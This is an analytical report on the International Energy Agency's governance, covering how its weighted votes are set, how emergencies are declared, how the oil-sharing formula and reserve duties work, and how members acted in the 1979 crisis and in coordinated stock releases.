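The unanimity rule discourages a review of the weights. The 100 oil consumption votes are a fixed total, so one member can gain only if another loses, and the member that stands to lose can veto the change. Members can agree more easily on an accession, because each of them gives up only a little and the Board, by keeping to the 1973 figures, avoids judging whose consumption has grown or shrunk. As a result, the weights drift further from actual consumption every year.

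Article 62 does not list the founding concepts that a change must follow, but Scott cites notes on them that the Secretariat sent to members in 1980 and 1991. Some of the concepts have been kept as ratios. For example, the special majority for a group-wide emergency required 12 of the 16 states in 1974 and requires 23 of 30 today, about three-quarters in both cases.

The Board has once changed a voting threshold to preserve its effect as membership grew. When a single member was short of oil, the treaty originally let the others stop the oil-sharing measures only if all but two states agreed, so an embargoed country needed two allies to keep the measures in force. Two allies are easier to find in a larger group, so in 1980, with Portugal about to join, the Board changed the rule to "all but three". Scott expected a further change to "all but four" if membership grew substantially. Membership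 has since grown from 22 to 30 voting states, and the rule is still "all but three".

The balance between the United States and Europe has held up less well. By 1992 the twelve Community members were more than half of the 22 states in the table, so they could already block a majority of the general votes. The other ten states had only 30 general votes, and a proposal needed 33 if every state voted. The twelve had 66 combined votes, one short of the number they needed to block an emergency decision. When Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, its members' total rose to 79, enough to block a majority of the combined votes too. The United States, meanwhile, has moved further from being able to block such a majority alone.

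The European Union's growth did not require the IEA to revise its votes, because paragraph 5 applies when a state joins or leaves the agency, and these states had joined the EU. The Board could have acted under paragraph 6, but the EU's members would have had to agree to a loss of power. The balance of votes therefore changed while the rule that new weights must respect the founding balance was still in force. EU members have no duty to vote together in the IEA, so the shift may matter little in practice.

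### If a large member leaves

Any member can leave on twelve months' notice under Article 69 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, and the United States has threatened to do so. If it did, the other 29 states in the voting table would have to agree unanimously on what to do with its 42 oil consumption votes. Article 62 provides no fallback if they cannot agree.

If the remaining members shared out the votes in proportion to their present holdings, Japan would have about 24 of the 100 and Germany about 12. The 20 EU members in the table would go from 29 votes to about 50. With their general votes, they would have some 110 of 187 combined votes, three short of the required majority. Latvia, another EU member, would probably add three votes, but the threshold would rise too, leaving the group one short. Rounding alone could make up the difference. Proportional redistribution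 would therefore come close to creating the European majority that the founders set out to prevent, and the remaining non-European members could cite paragraph 7 against it.

### Votes and present consumption

The next table compares six members' votes with their approximate oil consumption in the mid-2020s, in millions of barrels a day. The assumed total for the 30 states is about 45 million. The fourth column applies the founders' method to these figures.

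| State | Approximate consumption | Oil consumption votes in 2022 | Votes on present consumption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 42 | 44 | 2 too few |
| Japan | 3.2 | 14 | 7 | 7 too many |
| South Korea | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 5 too few |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4 | 5 | 1 too few |
| Germany | 2.1 | 7 | 5 | 2 too many |
| Italy | 1.3 | 5 | 3 | 2 too many |

These are rounded estimates, and they include the shipping and aviation fuel that the founders left out, so an official calculation might change several states' totals by a vote, but it would not remove the largest gaps. Japan has about twice the oil votes that its consumption would earn. South Korea uses nearly twice as much oil as Italy but has a fifth of Italy's oil votes.

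The American figure is close to the old one. The United States has grown along with the rest of the group, while Japan and much of western Europe burn less oil than they did in 1973. An update would move votes mainly from Japan to South Korea, with smaller gains for Canada and some other members.

The general votes soften these errors. If the weights followed present consumption, South Korea's combined votes would rise from 4 to 9, or from 2.1 to 4.7 per cent of the total, and Japan's would fall from 17 to 10. The largest practical effect would be on which states can block a majority. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain can now do so together, but under the updated weights even the four largest consumers would have only about 74 of the 77 votes required to block, so they would need a fifth state.

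Scott's view that new weights would change no decision was reasonable in 1994, before South Korea joined, and is probably still right for routine business. It is less likely to hold for a close vote in an emergency, the situation the weights were designed for.

### The OECD condition

These gaps concern countries that have a vote, but China and India, two of the world's three largest oil consumers, have none. Article 71 allows only OECD members "able and willing to meet the requirements of the Program" to join, and neither country belongs to the OECD.

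The condition suited the founders, who thought of the agency as a group of industrial market economies with democratic governments. It kept out the communist states, the developing countries and the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Scott saw this as an advantage, because members with similar economies and politics found it easier to agree. The exclusions also did the agency little harm in 1974, when China used roughly a million barrels a day and India about half a million, compared with 17 million in the United States.

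A few outside governments asked about membership over the next two decades and received little encouragement. In 1993 the agency began to offer non-members more co-operation, such as policy advice and places at selected meetings, and Scott noted that a review of the membership rule was possible. The rule has stayed in the treaty. China and India are association members, which gives them no votes and no part in the oil-sharing system.

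India formally asked for full membership in 2023, and the members agreed in 2024 to begin talks. According to the Executive Director, the process was almost complete in February 2026, but India was still an association member that autumn. Colombia, the most recent country to be invited, meets the condition of OECD membership. Brazil is a candidate for OECD membership, and a state can pursue both applications at once.

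India has three conceivable routes into the agency. It could join the OECD first, but that would take years and its government has not sought it. The members could amend Article 71, but this needs unanimity and, in some countries, approval by parliament. Or the agency could sign a separate agreement with India, as it did with Norway in 1975. When the Board approved the Norwegian agreement, it declared that the agreement "cannot in any fashion be invoked as a precedent". The Board could set that declaration aside, but a similar agreement would give India no vote on emergency measures.

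India would also have to show that it can carry out a member's duties. Before inviting a state, the Secretariat checks whether the state's oil stocks, laws and data reporting are adequate, and whether oil companies in the country will co-operate. The reserve requirement, 90 days of net imports, is heavy for a country that imports most of its oil.

Full membership for India would force the members to decide whether to keep using the 1973 figures. Those figures would give India one oil consumption vote, the same as Finland. India now uses about 5.5 million barrels a day, more than any member except the United States, and would receive about 11 votes based on present consumption. It has little reason to accept one. If the Board gave India 11 and kept the 1973 figures for everyone else, South Korea could fairly ask why it should still have only one.

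China's accession would raise the same question on a larger scale. China uses more than 16 million barrels of oil a day, so it would enter with about 27 of the 100 votes. If China and India both joined with votes based on present consumption, the United States would keep about 30. Every current member would have to accept the new weights, including the states that have never agreed to a review of their own.

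## How an emergency is declared

Under Articles 12 to 24 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, decide whether an oil shortage has passed one of the treaty's thresholds. If they find that it has, the emergency measures take effect unless a large majority of the governments on the Governing Board votes within days to stop them.

### The thresholds

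The treaty compares a loss of oil with final consumption, which is members' total domestic use of finished petroleum products. The consumption figures come from a base period, the most recent four quarters after allowing one quarter for data collection. For a shortage in October 2026, the base period would run from July 2025 to June 2026.

| Shortage | Article | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The group loses oil equal to at least 7 per cent of its consumption | 13 | Every member cuts consumption by 7 per cent, and members share oil |
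| The group loses oil equal to at least 12 per cent of its consumption | 14 | Every member cuts consumption by 10 per cent, and members share oil |
| One member's loss reduces its consumption by more than 7 per cent | 17 | That member bears the first 7 per cent, and the others supply the rest |
| Members' obligations to draw on reserves reach half of the required reserves | 15 and 20 | The Board decides on further measures |

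For a group that uses about 45 million barrels of oil a day, 7 per cent is roughly 3.2 million barrels and 12 per cent is 5.4 million.

Article 17 matters because an embargo can badly hurt one country without much affecting the group's total supply. If a country uses 600,000 barrels a day and loses half of that, the loss is less than 1 per cent of the group's consumption. The article also covers a major region of a country whose oil market is not fully integrated.

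A loss that the Secretariat can reasonably expect counts the same as one that has already happened. Tankers from the Persian Gulf take weeks to reach Europe or Japan, so the Secretariat could make a finding while normal cargoes were still arriving.

### How the Secretariat measures a loss

Scott describes the calculation in the second volume of the IEA's official history, relying on the Emergency Management Manual, the Board's crisis rulebook. The Secretariat subtracts "disrupted supplies" from "normal supplies" and checks whether the difference reaches 7 per cent of the normal figure. Normal supplies are consumption in the base period, which the Secretariat knows from governments' monthly statistics.

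Disrupted supplies are harder to establish, because the special questionnaires that oil companies and governments fill in during a crisis may not arrive in time for the first decision. In that case, the Secretariat starts from its latest quarterly forecast of oil supplies and assumes that members will lose the same proportion as the rest of the world. It also has to estimate the worldwide loss, using information from governments, diplomats and the oil industry.

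Suppose members used 45 million barrels a day in the base period and expected to receive the same amount before a war removed 8 per cent of the world's oil. The Secretariat would assume that they now receive 41.4 million, a loss of 3.6 million, or 8 per cent, which is past the threshold. If the forecast had been 46 million, perhaps because demand was growing, the same war would leave members with 42.3 million. That is just under 6 per cent below base-period consumption, too small a loss for a finding. An error of a million barrels a day in the pre-war forecast could therefore determine whether the treaty applies.

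The base period moves forward every quarter until emergency measures are in force, and then it stays fixed. If a shortage builds up slowly, quarters of reduced consumption enter the base period, so the measured loss shrinks even though members have no more oil than before.

### Shortages that do not count

In June 1980 Ulf Lantzke, the Executive Director, explained in a letter to the heads of the national delegations that some losses above 7 per cent would still not lead to a finding. A case concerning Sweden had raised the question of how the Secretariat makes findings. The IEA printed the letter in the third volume of its history.

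According to Lantzke, the treaty's negotiators had in mind export cuts that producing countries made for political or economic reasons, and interruptions due to war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. They did not mean to cover ordinary market fluctuations, the oil industry's routine operating problems or strikes. On this reading, a long strike in a producing country would not justify a finding, however much oil the members lost.

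Lantzke also excluded shortages that would soon end. The treaty refers to a member that "sustains" a reduction, which he took to mean enduring a loss for some time. His practical reason was that a trial run of the sharing system suggested members would need about three months to balance their supplies. If the agency stopped the sharing earlier, some countries could be left with oil they did not want, and the start-up costs would be wasted.

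The argument from the word "sustains" is weaker than the practical one. The French and German versions of the treaty are equally authentic, and their verbs, *subit* and *erleidet*, both mean roughly "suffers" and do not suggest any particular length of time. Lantzke acknowledged that one delegation had pointed out other possible readings. The Board still wrote his letter into the manual, which directs the Secretariat to follow the letter.

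The exclusion also makes the Secretariat's job harder, because officials deciding whether a shortage will soon end have to predict how long a war or an embargo will last. This prediction is partly political, although the founders wanted the finding to be administrative.

### The timetable

Before making a finding, the Secretariat must consult oil companies and keep the Management Committee, on which every member country sits, informed of its deliberations. Governments are therefore likely to know a finding is coming. Article 19 sets no deadline for these deliberations, and the timetable starts only when the Secretariat reports its finding.

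| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat reports its finding | Immediately | 0 |
| The Management Committee meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| The Committee reports to the Board | 48 hours | 4 |
| The Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| The Board's time for stopping or changing the measures runs out | 48 hours | 8 |
| Members carry out the measures | 15 days | 23 |

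Scott gives the total as twenty-four days, one more than these periods add up to, and does not explain the difference. He expected governments to move much faster in an urgent case.

The Board took over the Management Committee's work in the agency's early years, according to the first volume of the IEA's history, so senior officials could check the data and consider the finding at the same meeting. The Board can also shorten the fifteen-day period by special majority. If every government agreed, the measures could in theory start on the first day of the crisis.

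### The reversed vote

After a finding, the measures take effect as the treaty describes unless the Board votes to stop them, activate only some of them or change the deadline. Each of these decisions needs a special majority.

Stopping group-wide measures takes at least 23 states with 114 combined votes, so any eight states can block a decision to stop them. A smaller group can do the same if it has 77 combined votes. No single state can prevent activation or block a decision to stop the measures, since even the United States has only 45 votes.

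Suppose the Board is divided, with twenty governments wanting to stop group-wide measures and ten wanting them to go ahead. The measures go ahead, because stopping them requires twenty-three governments. If starting the measures had required an ordinary majority, the ten would have failed whatever their size, because they hold only a third of the general votes.

A member whose own supply has failed has even stronger protection. At least 27 states must vote to stop the others from supplying it, however much oil each state consumes, so the member needs only three allies to block that decision.

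A crisis can pass several thresholds at once. If the group lost 13 per cent of its oil and Ireland and Portugal each lost much more, the Board would have to take four separate decisions. It would decide whether to stop the measures for a 12 per cent loss, then those for a 7 per cent loss, and then the supply of oil to each country. Governments that objected to a 10 per cent cut in consumption could stop that and leave the 7 per cent cut in place. Even if 25 states stopped all the group-wide measures, they would need two more to stop the supply of oil to Ireland.

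A decision to stop the measures is also easier to undo than to make. Under Article 19, the Board can reverse it at any time by ordinary majority. This still takes 114 combined votes, but only 15 states need to be in favor if every member state votes.

In February 1995 the Board adopted a policy that, in a shortage above the 7 per cent threshold, it would normally first consider lighter measures, such as selling oil stocks and reducing demand, and prepare oil sharing in case they were not enough. The policy did not change the treaty, so once the Secretariat makes a finding, the Board still needs a special majority to delay oil sharing while it tries other measures. Eight states that disagree with the delay can insist on the treaty measures.

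The same decision may have had more effect on the finding. The Board asked the Secretariat to take full account of planned stock sales and demand cuts when it reports whether a shortage has reached the threshold. If those measures seem likely to make up for the lost oil, the Secretariat has a reason not to make a finding, and without one the timetable never starts. But the decision states that it does not limit the Executive Director's functions, so the Secretariat could still make the finding.

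### When the Secretariat makes no finding

Lantzke's letter requires the Secretariat to report a decision not to make a finding, so that members can challenge it. Under Article 21, any member can ask for a finding, and the Secretariat has 72 hours to make one. If it does not, the member can call a meeting of the Management Committee within another 48 hours. If any member asks, the Committee must then report to the Board within 48 hours, and the Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report. The Board therefore meets at most nine days after the member's first request.

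The Board can then decide by majority that the shortage has passed a threshold, and the measures become active. Article 21 sets no deadline for this vote and does not repeat Article 19's fifteen-day limit for carrying out the measures.

If the Secretariat makes a finding, a country under embargo needs only three allies to keep the measures in force. If the Secretariat refuses, the country needs an ordinary majority, which takes at least 15 states if all members vote.

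Lantzke described the two procedures as a carefully designed balance. If the Secretariat makes a finding, governments can overturn it only with a very large majority, but if it makes no finding, they can act with an ordinary majority. In theory the system therefore favours activation, but a small embargoed country might struggle to persuade 14 other governments that the Secretariat had misjudged its shortage, especially as they would have to supply the oil.

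Article 22 allows a unanimous Board to activate measures outside the treaty at any time. Scott thought the Board could also use this article to activate the treaty's own measures early.

The Board has read Article 22 broadly before. Under Article 18, it was to settle the details of the base period by July 1975, but it did not do so until 1980. The agency's legal counsel advised that the date was only a target, and most members seemed to agree, but the Board relied on Article 22 to be safe.

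### Deeper cuts and the end of an emergency

If a shortage continues, members may use up their reserves. The Secretariat must make another finding when their obligations to draw on reserves have reached half of the required stocks, or are likely to. The Board then has up to nine days to decide on further measures, such as deeper cuts in consumption. These measures do not take effect automatically. They need a special majority, so eight states can block them, in which case the cuts and oil sharing already in force continue.

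The Secretariat repeats its calculation every month during an emergency. When it finds that the loss has fallen below a threshold, or soon will, Article 23 gives the Committee and the Board up to nine days to review the finding. The measures then end unless a special majority votes to keep them. For example, if the group's loss fell from 13 to 9 per cent, the required cut in consumption would fall from 10 to 7 per cent and oil sharing would continue.

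The Board can also end the measures without a finding, under Article 24, but this takes a special majority too. A member that wants to end the emergency can ask the Secretariat for a finding, but if the Secretariat refuses, the member cannot turn to an ordinary majority of the Board, as it could to start one.

The table sets out what happens when the Board fails to agree, and the votes needed for a different outcome.

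| Situation | Outcome if the Board cannot agree | To change it for group-wide measures | To change it for help to one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat finds that a shortage has passed a threshold | The measures start | 23 states with 114 combined votes | 27 states |
| The Secretariat makes no finding of a shortage | Nothing starts | Ordinary majority | Ordinary majority |
| The Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased | The measures end | 23 states with 114 combined votes | 27 states |
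| The measures are in force and the Secretariat has not found that the shortage has eased | The measures continue | 23 states with 114 combined votes | 27 states |

The outcome therefore follows the Secretariat's assessment unless enough governments disagree. A country under embargo can lose this protection quickly. While the Secretariat puts the country's loss above 7 per cent, the country needs three allies to keep receiving help. Once the Secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below that level, the country needs 26 allies, and any four states can let the help end.

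### The IEA's account on its own website

The IEA describes the rule differently on its public page about its structure, where it states that "unanimity is required for the activation of emergency measures specified in the IEP Agreement" (the 1974 treaty). If this were right, any member government could prevent oil sharing by voting against it.

Under Articles 19 and 21, a single vote against activation is not enough to block the emergency measures. Article 62 also requires a special majority for decisions "not to activate" them, a rule that would have no purpose if one vote were enough.

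The possible error dates back to at least December 2020. An archived copy of the IEA's page from that month has the same sentence, right after explaining that unanimity applies except where the treaty calls for a majority or special majority. The current page mentions only a "qualified majority". The consolidated treaty text of February 2022 keeps all the articles on activation, so an amendment between 1974 and that date cannot explain the claim.

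The simplest explanation is that the IEA's website summarises Article 22 incorrectly. The article requires unanimity for emergency measures "not provided for in this Agreement", and without the word "not" it would match the website's rule almost exactly. The agency may instead have been describing its usual practice of consensus, which Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* contrasts with its elaborate voting rules. Neither explanation is certain, because the IEA does not cite an article for its statement.

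### What the Secretariat's power rests on

Article 19 itself gives the Secretariat the authority to make findings and requires it to make one when the conditions are met. Governments cannot take this task away without amending the treaty, which needs unanimity. The Executive Director makes the decision, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role*.

The Executive Director is not independent of governments. The Board appoints the Director every four years, and under Article 59 the Director and staff are responsible to the agency's governing bodies. The Secretariat also depends on governments and oil companies for its figures. Under Articles 32 and 33, members must provide data on their oil supply, consumption and reserves, and make sure that companies provide what is needed. A government that wanted to avoid a finding could delay its figures or dispute them.

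A government can raise doubts while the Secretariat is still deliberating, or argue that the shortage will soon end. It can also challenge the data in the Management Committee, whose report must include its members' views, but the Committee cannot reject the finding. Only the Board can stop the measures from taking effect. It can do so without showing that the Secretariat was wrong, for example by accepting the figures but deciding that oil sharing would do more harm than good. The treaty names no court or arbitrator that could annul a finding.

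Governments can more easily limit the Secretariat's discretion by changing the rules for calculating a shortage before one happens. If an ordinary majority is still enough to revise the manual, as it was to adopt the first version in 1976, 15 states with 114 combined votes could make findings less likely. The same governments would need eight more states to stop the measures after a finding.

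## How oil is shared once an emergency begins

Once emergency measures take effect, the Secretariat works out how much oil each member may keep. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, that amount depends on how much oil the member uses and how large a reserve it must hold.

### Reserves

Each member must hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of its net imports, based on the previous calendar year. According to Scott's official history for the IEA, the Governing Board raised the requirement from 60 days to 70 in mid-1976 and to 90 starting in January 1980.

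A country that uses 1.5 million barrels a day and imports a million of them therefore needs 90 million barrels in reserve. That would replace all its imports for 90 days, or a fifth of them for 450 days.

The IEA counts companies' commercial stocks of crude oil and refined products as well as oil that governments own. It includes oil in refinery tanks, terminals and tankers in port, but excludes oil in pipelines, road tankers, service stations, ships at sea and military stores. It then deducts 10 per cent for oil that nobody could get out in a crisis, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank.

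Some countries keep part of their reserves abroad, under agreements in which the host government promises to let the oil leave in an emergency. Companies can also buy "tickets", where the seller sets aside oil for a fee, usually for three months, and the buyer may purchase it in a crisis. The seller can't count those barrels towards its own reserve requirement.

The calculation of net imports excludes naphtha, a light product that the chemical industry uses as a raw material, and fuel for international shipping. It also excludes oil that a country imports to fill its reserves, since otherwise building them up would raise the target.

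Net exporters have no such duty because it depends on imports. IntelliNews' *How long would countries' oil stocks last* lists the United States, Canada, Norway and Mexico as exempt for this reason. The United States still had about 415 million barrels in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve before the coordinated stock release of March 2026.

The duty to hold oil stocks also shrinks when a recession reduces imports, which could leave a country short when its economy recovers. In 1982 the Board asked members to try to keep 90 days of their average imports over the previous three years if that was more than the duty required. Most members have held more than they must, but a few have fallen short. The Board can urge them to catch up, and in the early 1990s it asked them for timetables for doing so.

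### Demand restraint

Governments choose how to make the compulsory cut of 7 or 10 per cent in oil consumption, but they must have a programme ready in advance. Scott lists publicity campaigns, speed limits, restrictions on weekend driving, temperature rules for buildings, higher fuel taxes and rationing.

Reserves are easier to check than demand restraint. An inspector can compare the oil in a country's tanks with its target, but nobody can be sure how much fuel a speed limit will save until it has been in force for some time. Scott concedes that this uncertainty weakens the commitment in practice.

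Requiring every country to cut the same percentage is simple, but it doesn't account for earlier savings. A country that reduced its oil use two years before the crisis must still cut 7 per cent from its smaller base period figure. Its remaining consumption may be harder to reduce than that of a country that has made no such savings.

Under Article 16, a country can use reserves above its required level instead of cutting consumption. A net exporter's required level is zero, so on a plain reading it could use its entire reserve this way. A 7 per cent cut in US consumption would be about 1.4 million barrels a day. The 415 million barrels the United States held in reserve before the March 2026 release would have covered that for almost 300 days.

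### The formula

Article 7 sets out the calculation for a group-wide emergency in four steps.

1. A country's permitted consumption is its consumption in the base period less the compulsory 7 or 10 per cent.
2. The group shortfall is the permitted consumption of all members together, minus the oil available to them.
3. A country's reserve drawdown obligation is its share of the group's total reserve commitment, multiplied by the group shortfall.
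4. Its supply right is its permitted consumption minus its reserve drawdown obligation.

The Secretariat then compares each country's supply right with its normal production plus its actual net imports. A country with less than its supply right may claim the difference, and a country with more must supply the difference to others.

Suppose countries A, B and C form a group and consume 10, 6 and 4 units of oil a day. A produces 6 units and imports 4, while B and C import everything. An embargo then cuts B's imports by 2 units, a tenth of the group's supply, so every country must reduce consumption by 7 per cent.

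| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal net imports | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Oil available after the embargo | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Permitted consumption | 9.3 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.6 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Supply right | 9.13 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 18 |
| Result | Supplies 0.87 | Receives 1.32 | Supplies 0.45 | 0 |

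The group is allowed to consume 18.6 units but has only 18, so the shortfall is 0.6. B has 6 of the group's 14 units of net imports, so it has six-fourteenths of the reserve commitments. Its drawdown obligation is six-fourteenths of 0.6, or about 0.26.

B covers its loss of 2 units by using 0.42 less, taking 0.26 from its reserves and receiving 1.32 from A and C. A supplies 0.87 of that, with 0.7 coming from lower consumption and 0.17 from its reserves. C supplies the other 0.45, with 0.28 coming from lower consumption and 0.17 from its reserves. A and C have the same drawdown obligation because they import the same amount, although A uses two and a half times as much oil.

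The drawdown obligation affects how much oil a country may keep, but the country does not have to release oil from its reserves. C could instead cut consumption by a further 0.17 units. If it saves more than the compulsory 7 per cent, its supply right stays the same and it keeps what it saves.

The same rule works as a penalty. If C ignores the duty to restrain demand, its supply right is the same 3.55 units as if it had complied, and it must find the missing 0.45 itself. A country without the reserves it promised gets no extra oil either. Scott considers this an effective sanction, although the treaty does not use the word "sanction".

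The penalty is mild, however, for a country with full reserves. C should have 360 units in store, or 90 days of imports, so it could keep consuming as much as before the embargo for more than two years by drawing 0.45 units a day from its reserves. That would break its promise to cut demand, and its partners' likely reaction is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

The formula also produces an odd result when the group's loss reaches 12 per cent, because the cut members must make in consumption rises from 7 to 10 per cent. If the group lost 2.3 units (11.5 per cent), reserves would have to cover a shortfall of 0.9 units. If it lost 2.4 units (12 per cent), they would have to cover only 0.4. A slightly larger loss would therefore more than halve the draw on reserves. The treaty's annex asked officials to look for "possible mathematical and statistical anomalies", and this looks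 like one, though it may result from having only two levels of restraint.

The sharing covers only members' oil. Under Article 11, the group should not try to increase its share of the world's supply during an emergency, and members may continue to export to other countries. In 1979 and 1980 the United States made a separate promise to sell oil to Israel in a shortage, in amounts calculated by the IEA's rules.

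### When one member loses its oil

When only one member is short of oil, it cuts its consumption by 7 per cent, and Article 8 divides the rest of its shortfall among the other members in proportion to their consumption.

Suppose B loses 1 unit instead of 2. The group has lost only 5 per cent of its oil, but B has lost a sixth of its own. B cuts its consumption by 0.42 units and claims the other 0.58. A supplies 0.41 and C supplies 0.17, which is about 4 per cent of consumption for each of them.

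A and C don't have to cut demand in this case. They can find the oil however they like, for example by releasing reserves. Reserve commitments don't affect the calculation, so a country that imports nothing has the same duty to help as an importer that uses the same amount of oil.

### Votes and burdens

Members' duties to cut demand and to help a single member depend on their oil consumption, as their oil consumption votes do, but the duties are based on recent figures instead of those for 1973. Reserve duties depend on net imports, which have never affected the votes.

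The difference matters most for the United States. In 1974 it was a large importer and had a reserve commitment like everyone else. In the example, if A produced all 10 units it uses, it would have no reserve commitment. After B's loss of 2 units, A would supply 0.7 instead of 0.87, C would supply 0.52 instead of 0.45, and B would receive 1.22 instead of 1.32. A's votes would not change, because its consumption would be the same.

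The next table applies the formula to a case in which the present members lose 10 per cent of their oil. It uses the rounded consumption figures from the earlier comparison with votes, and assumes that members with a reserve duty import oil roughly in proportion to what they use. The last column combines the cut in demand with the reserve drawdown.

| State | Oil consumption votes | Combined votes | Demand cut | Reserve drawdown | Total burden |
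|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 24% | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Japan | 14% | 9% | 7% | 15% | 10% |
| South Korea | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 7% |
| Germany | 7% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Canada | 4% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Italy | 5% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| The nine states without oil consumption votes, together | 0% | 14% | 3% | 6% | 4% |

South Korea has about 2 per cent of the combined votes but would bear some 7 per cent of the burden, because it has grown so much since 1973 and produces almost no oil. Its actual share of the burden may be a little lower, since the reserve rule leaves out naphtha, which its large chemical industry uses. The same applies to Japan to a lesser degree.

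The nine smallest consumers have 14 per cent of the combined votes but bear about 4 per cent of the burden. Each still has to store 90 days of imports, which may be expensive for a country with few suitable tanks.

Japan's burden is close to its share of the combined votes, because its reserve duty makes up for its small share of the demand cut. Japan also stores far more than the minimum. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, the Japanese government held 263 million barrels in December 2025, and Japanese law requires companies to hold about 220 million more.

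The United States' share of a shortage is larger than its share of the combined votes but smaller than its share of the oil consumption votes. That share falls as the shortage deepens, because the compulsory cut in consumption stops at 10 per cent unless the Board raises it, and importers' reserves cover the rest. In a 20 per cent loss of supply, the American share would be about 22 per cent.

The sharing rules are unfavorable to the United States when a single member loses its supply. If Germany lost a million barrels a day, it would bear about 150,000 itself and claim the other 850,000 from the remaining members. The United States uses almost half of the oil those members consume, so it would have to supply about 400,000. In a vote to stop this help, it would have 3 of the 90 general votes.

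The treaty formula does not govern coordinated stock releases. For these, the agency works out country shares from consumption in the latest four quarters, according to *Energy security data and indicators at the IEA* (Gervais, 2025). Members' pledges in March 2026 give a rough check on the table (IEA, 2026). South Korea pledged 22.5 million barrels and Germany 19.5 million, although Germany has seven oil consumption votes and South Korea has one. The United States pledged 40 per cent of the total and Japan 19 per cent, far above Japan's share of consumption.

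### How companies move the oil

The formula determines how much oil each country should have, but companies own most of the cargoes, ships and refineries and know where the oil is. According to Scott, in 1994 the agency was working with about forty companies, which handled some 70 per cent of the international oil supply.

In a crisis these companies report their production, imports, exports and stocks directly to the Secretariat each month, covering the two previous months, the current month and the next two. Governments collect the same information from other companies. The Secretariat needs the forecasts because it has to redirect oil already on its way.

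Scott describes three ways of moving oil from countries with a surplus to countries that need it:

- Companies rearrange their own deliveries once they know which countries have claims.
- If that is not enough, the agency asks companies for specific offers. The Executive Director, acting as Allocation Co-ordinator, must approve each one.
- If a gap remains, member governments acting through the Standing Group on Emergency Questions can decide that governments must give companies direct orders. The decision binds the governments concerned.

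In the example, A does not have to export any of the oil it produces. A company with refineries in both A and B could send B a tanker that was due to unload in A. If no single company can arrange the whole transaction, one may offer to supply oil and another to receive it. Supply experts on loan from the companies then match the offers in Paris. The process repeats every month until the emergency ends.

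The country that receives the oil has to pay for it. The Board's early rules discouraged abnormal profits and favoured long-term contract prices over the prices of single cargoes, which can jump in a crisis. The industry's advisory board objected, and governments came to doubt that companies would volunteer oil for less than they could get elsewhere. In 1983 the Board dropped the references to abnormal profits and accepted all types of market transaction as a guide to price. Since 1994 the rules have let the buyer and seller set the price, based on comparable deals. A country under embargo therefore has a claim to oil under the formula, but may have to pay a crisis price for it.

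### Protection from competition law

Companies that exchange confidential figures and decide together where oil should go may be breaking competition law, even if governments asked them to. In the United States, private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In the agency's early days, some companies therefore delayed helping until Washington and Brussels had offered them protection.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave American companies an antitrust defence, but only for actions under an approved agreement between the government and the companies. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) sets out the conditions. A federal employee must attend every meeting, companies must keep their records for five years, and officials can forbid a joint action after learning of it. Eleven companies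 were taking part in 1998, including Exxon, Mobil, Chevron and Texaco.

The United States has influence over oil sharing beyond its votes, because American companies can start joint action to share oil only after the President determines that an international energy supply emergency exists. If the treaty measures took effect without that determination, the United States would still have its treaty duties, but its companies would risk lawsuits if they worked together to carry them out. That would make oil sharing much harder.

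In Europe, the companies first relied on a 1976 letter in which the European Commission's head of competition accepted the plan, subject to conditions. By the early 1980s they feared that the letter would not protect them if a government or a private company sued. The Commission granted a formal ten-year exemption in December 1983 and renewed it for another ten years in 1994.

The American defence originally covered only the treaty's sharing system. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the agency planned a release of emergency stocks instead, and the law prevented it from asking American companies for their views on the plan. Congress extended the defence to coordinated stock releases in 1998.

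## What the IEA did in real oil crises

The IEA's members have never shared oil under the treaty formula. The second volume of the IEA's official history, which runs to early 1995, reports that they had not needed the sharing system by then. In March 2026 the IEA counted six emergency collective actions since 1974, all of them coordinated stock releases.

There is also little sign of weighted voting. The recorded disagreements in the Governing Board, over the emergency manual in 1976 and the budget for 1994, did not arise during crises. Accounts of the six releases describe agreement among the members and give no vote counts. The Board came closest to a contested decision on the treaty's own emergency measures in 1979, when Sweden asked the other members for oil.

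### The Iranian revolution

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, after months of strikes and political unrest. Countries outside the communist bloc were using about 52 million barrels a day, of which the OPEC states produced about 38 million. Executive Director Ulf Lantzke asked oil companies and governments for the detailed monthly figures they provide in an emergency. By March 1979 the Secretariat had concluded that the members' combined loss was too small for oil sharing, although some had each lost more than 7 per cent of their supply.

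On 1–2 March the Board agreed that members would cut their demand on the world market by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of their consumption. They could save oil, switch to other fuels or produce more at home. The governments called this a political commitment without legal force, and they did not divide the cut among themselves. Scott thinks both choices weakened the plan, because nobody could say which government had failed to do its part.

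When ministers met in May, the market was still 2 million barrels a day short. In October the Board was still urging members to reach the target by the end of the year. Oil then cost $25 to $30 a barrel, about twice as much as in January. In December ministers finally set import targets for each country.

The group's loss never came close to 7 per cent, yet Scott describes the economic damage as severe. The founders had defined an emergency by the number of barrels lost. In 1979 a fairly small loss doubled the price, and the treaty had no measures for such a price rise.

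### Sweden's request

Sweden was short of oil by more than 7 per cent and asked for the single-member measures, under which the other members supply a country that has lost that much. The Board took up the request straight after the ministers' meeting in May 1979, found too little support, and told the Secretariat to study the case further and consult the oil companies. According to Scott, no other member formally requested activation in the agency's first twenty years.

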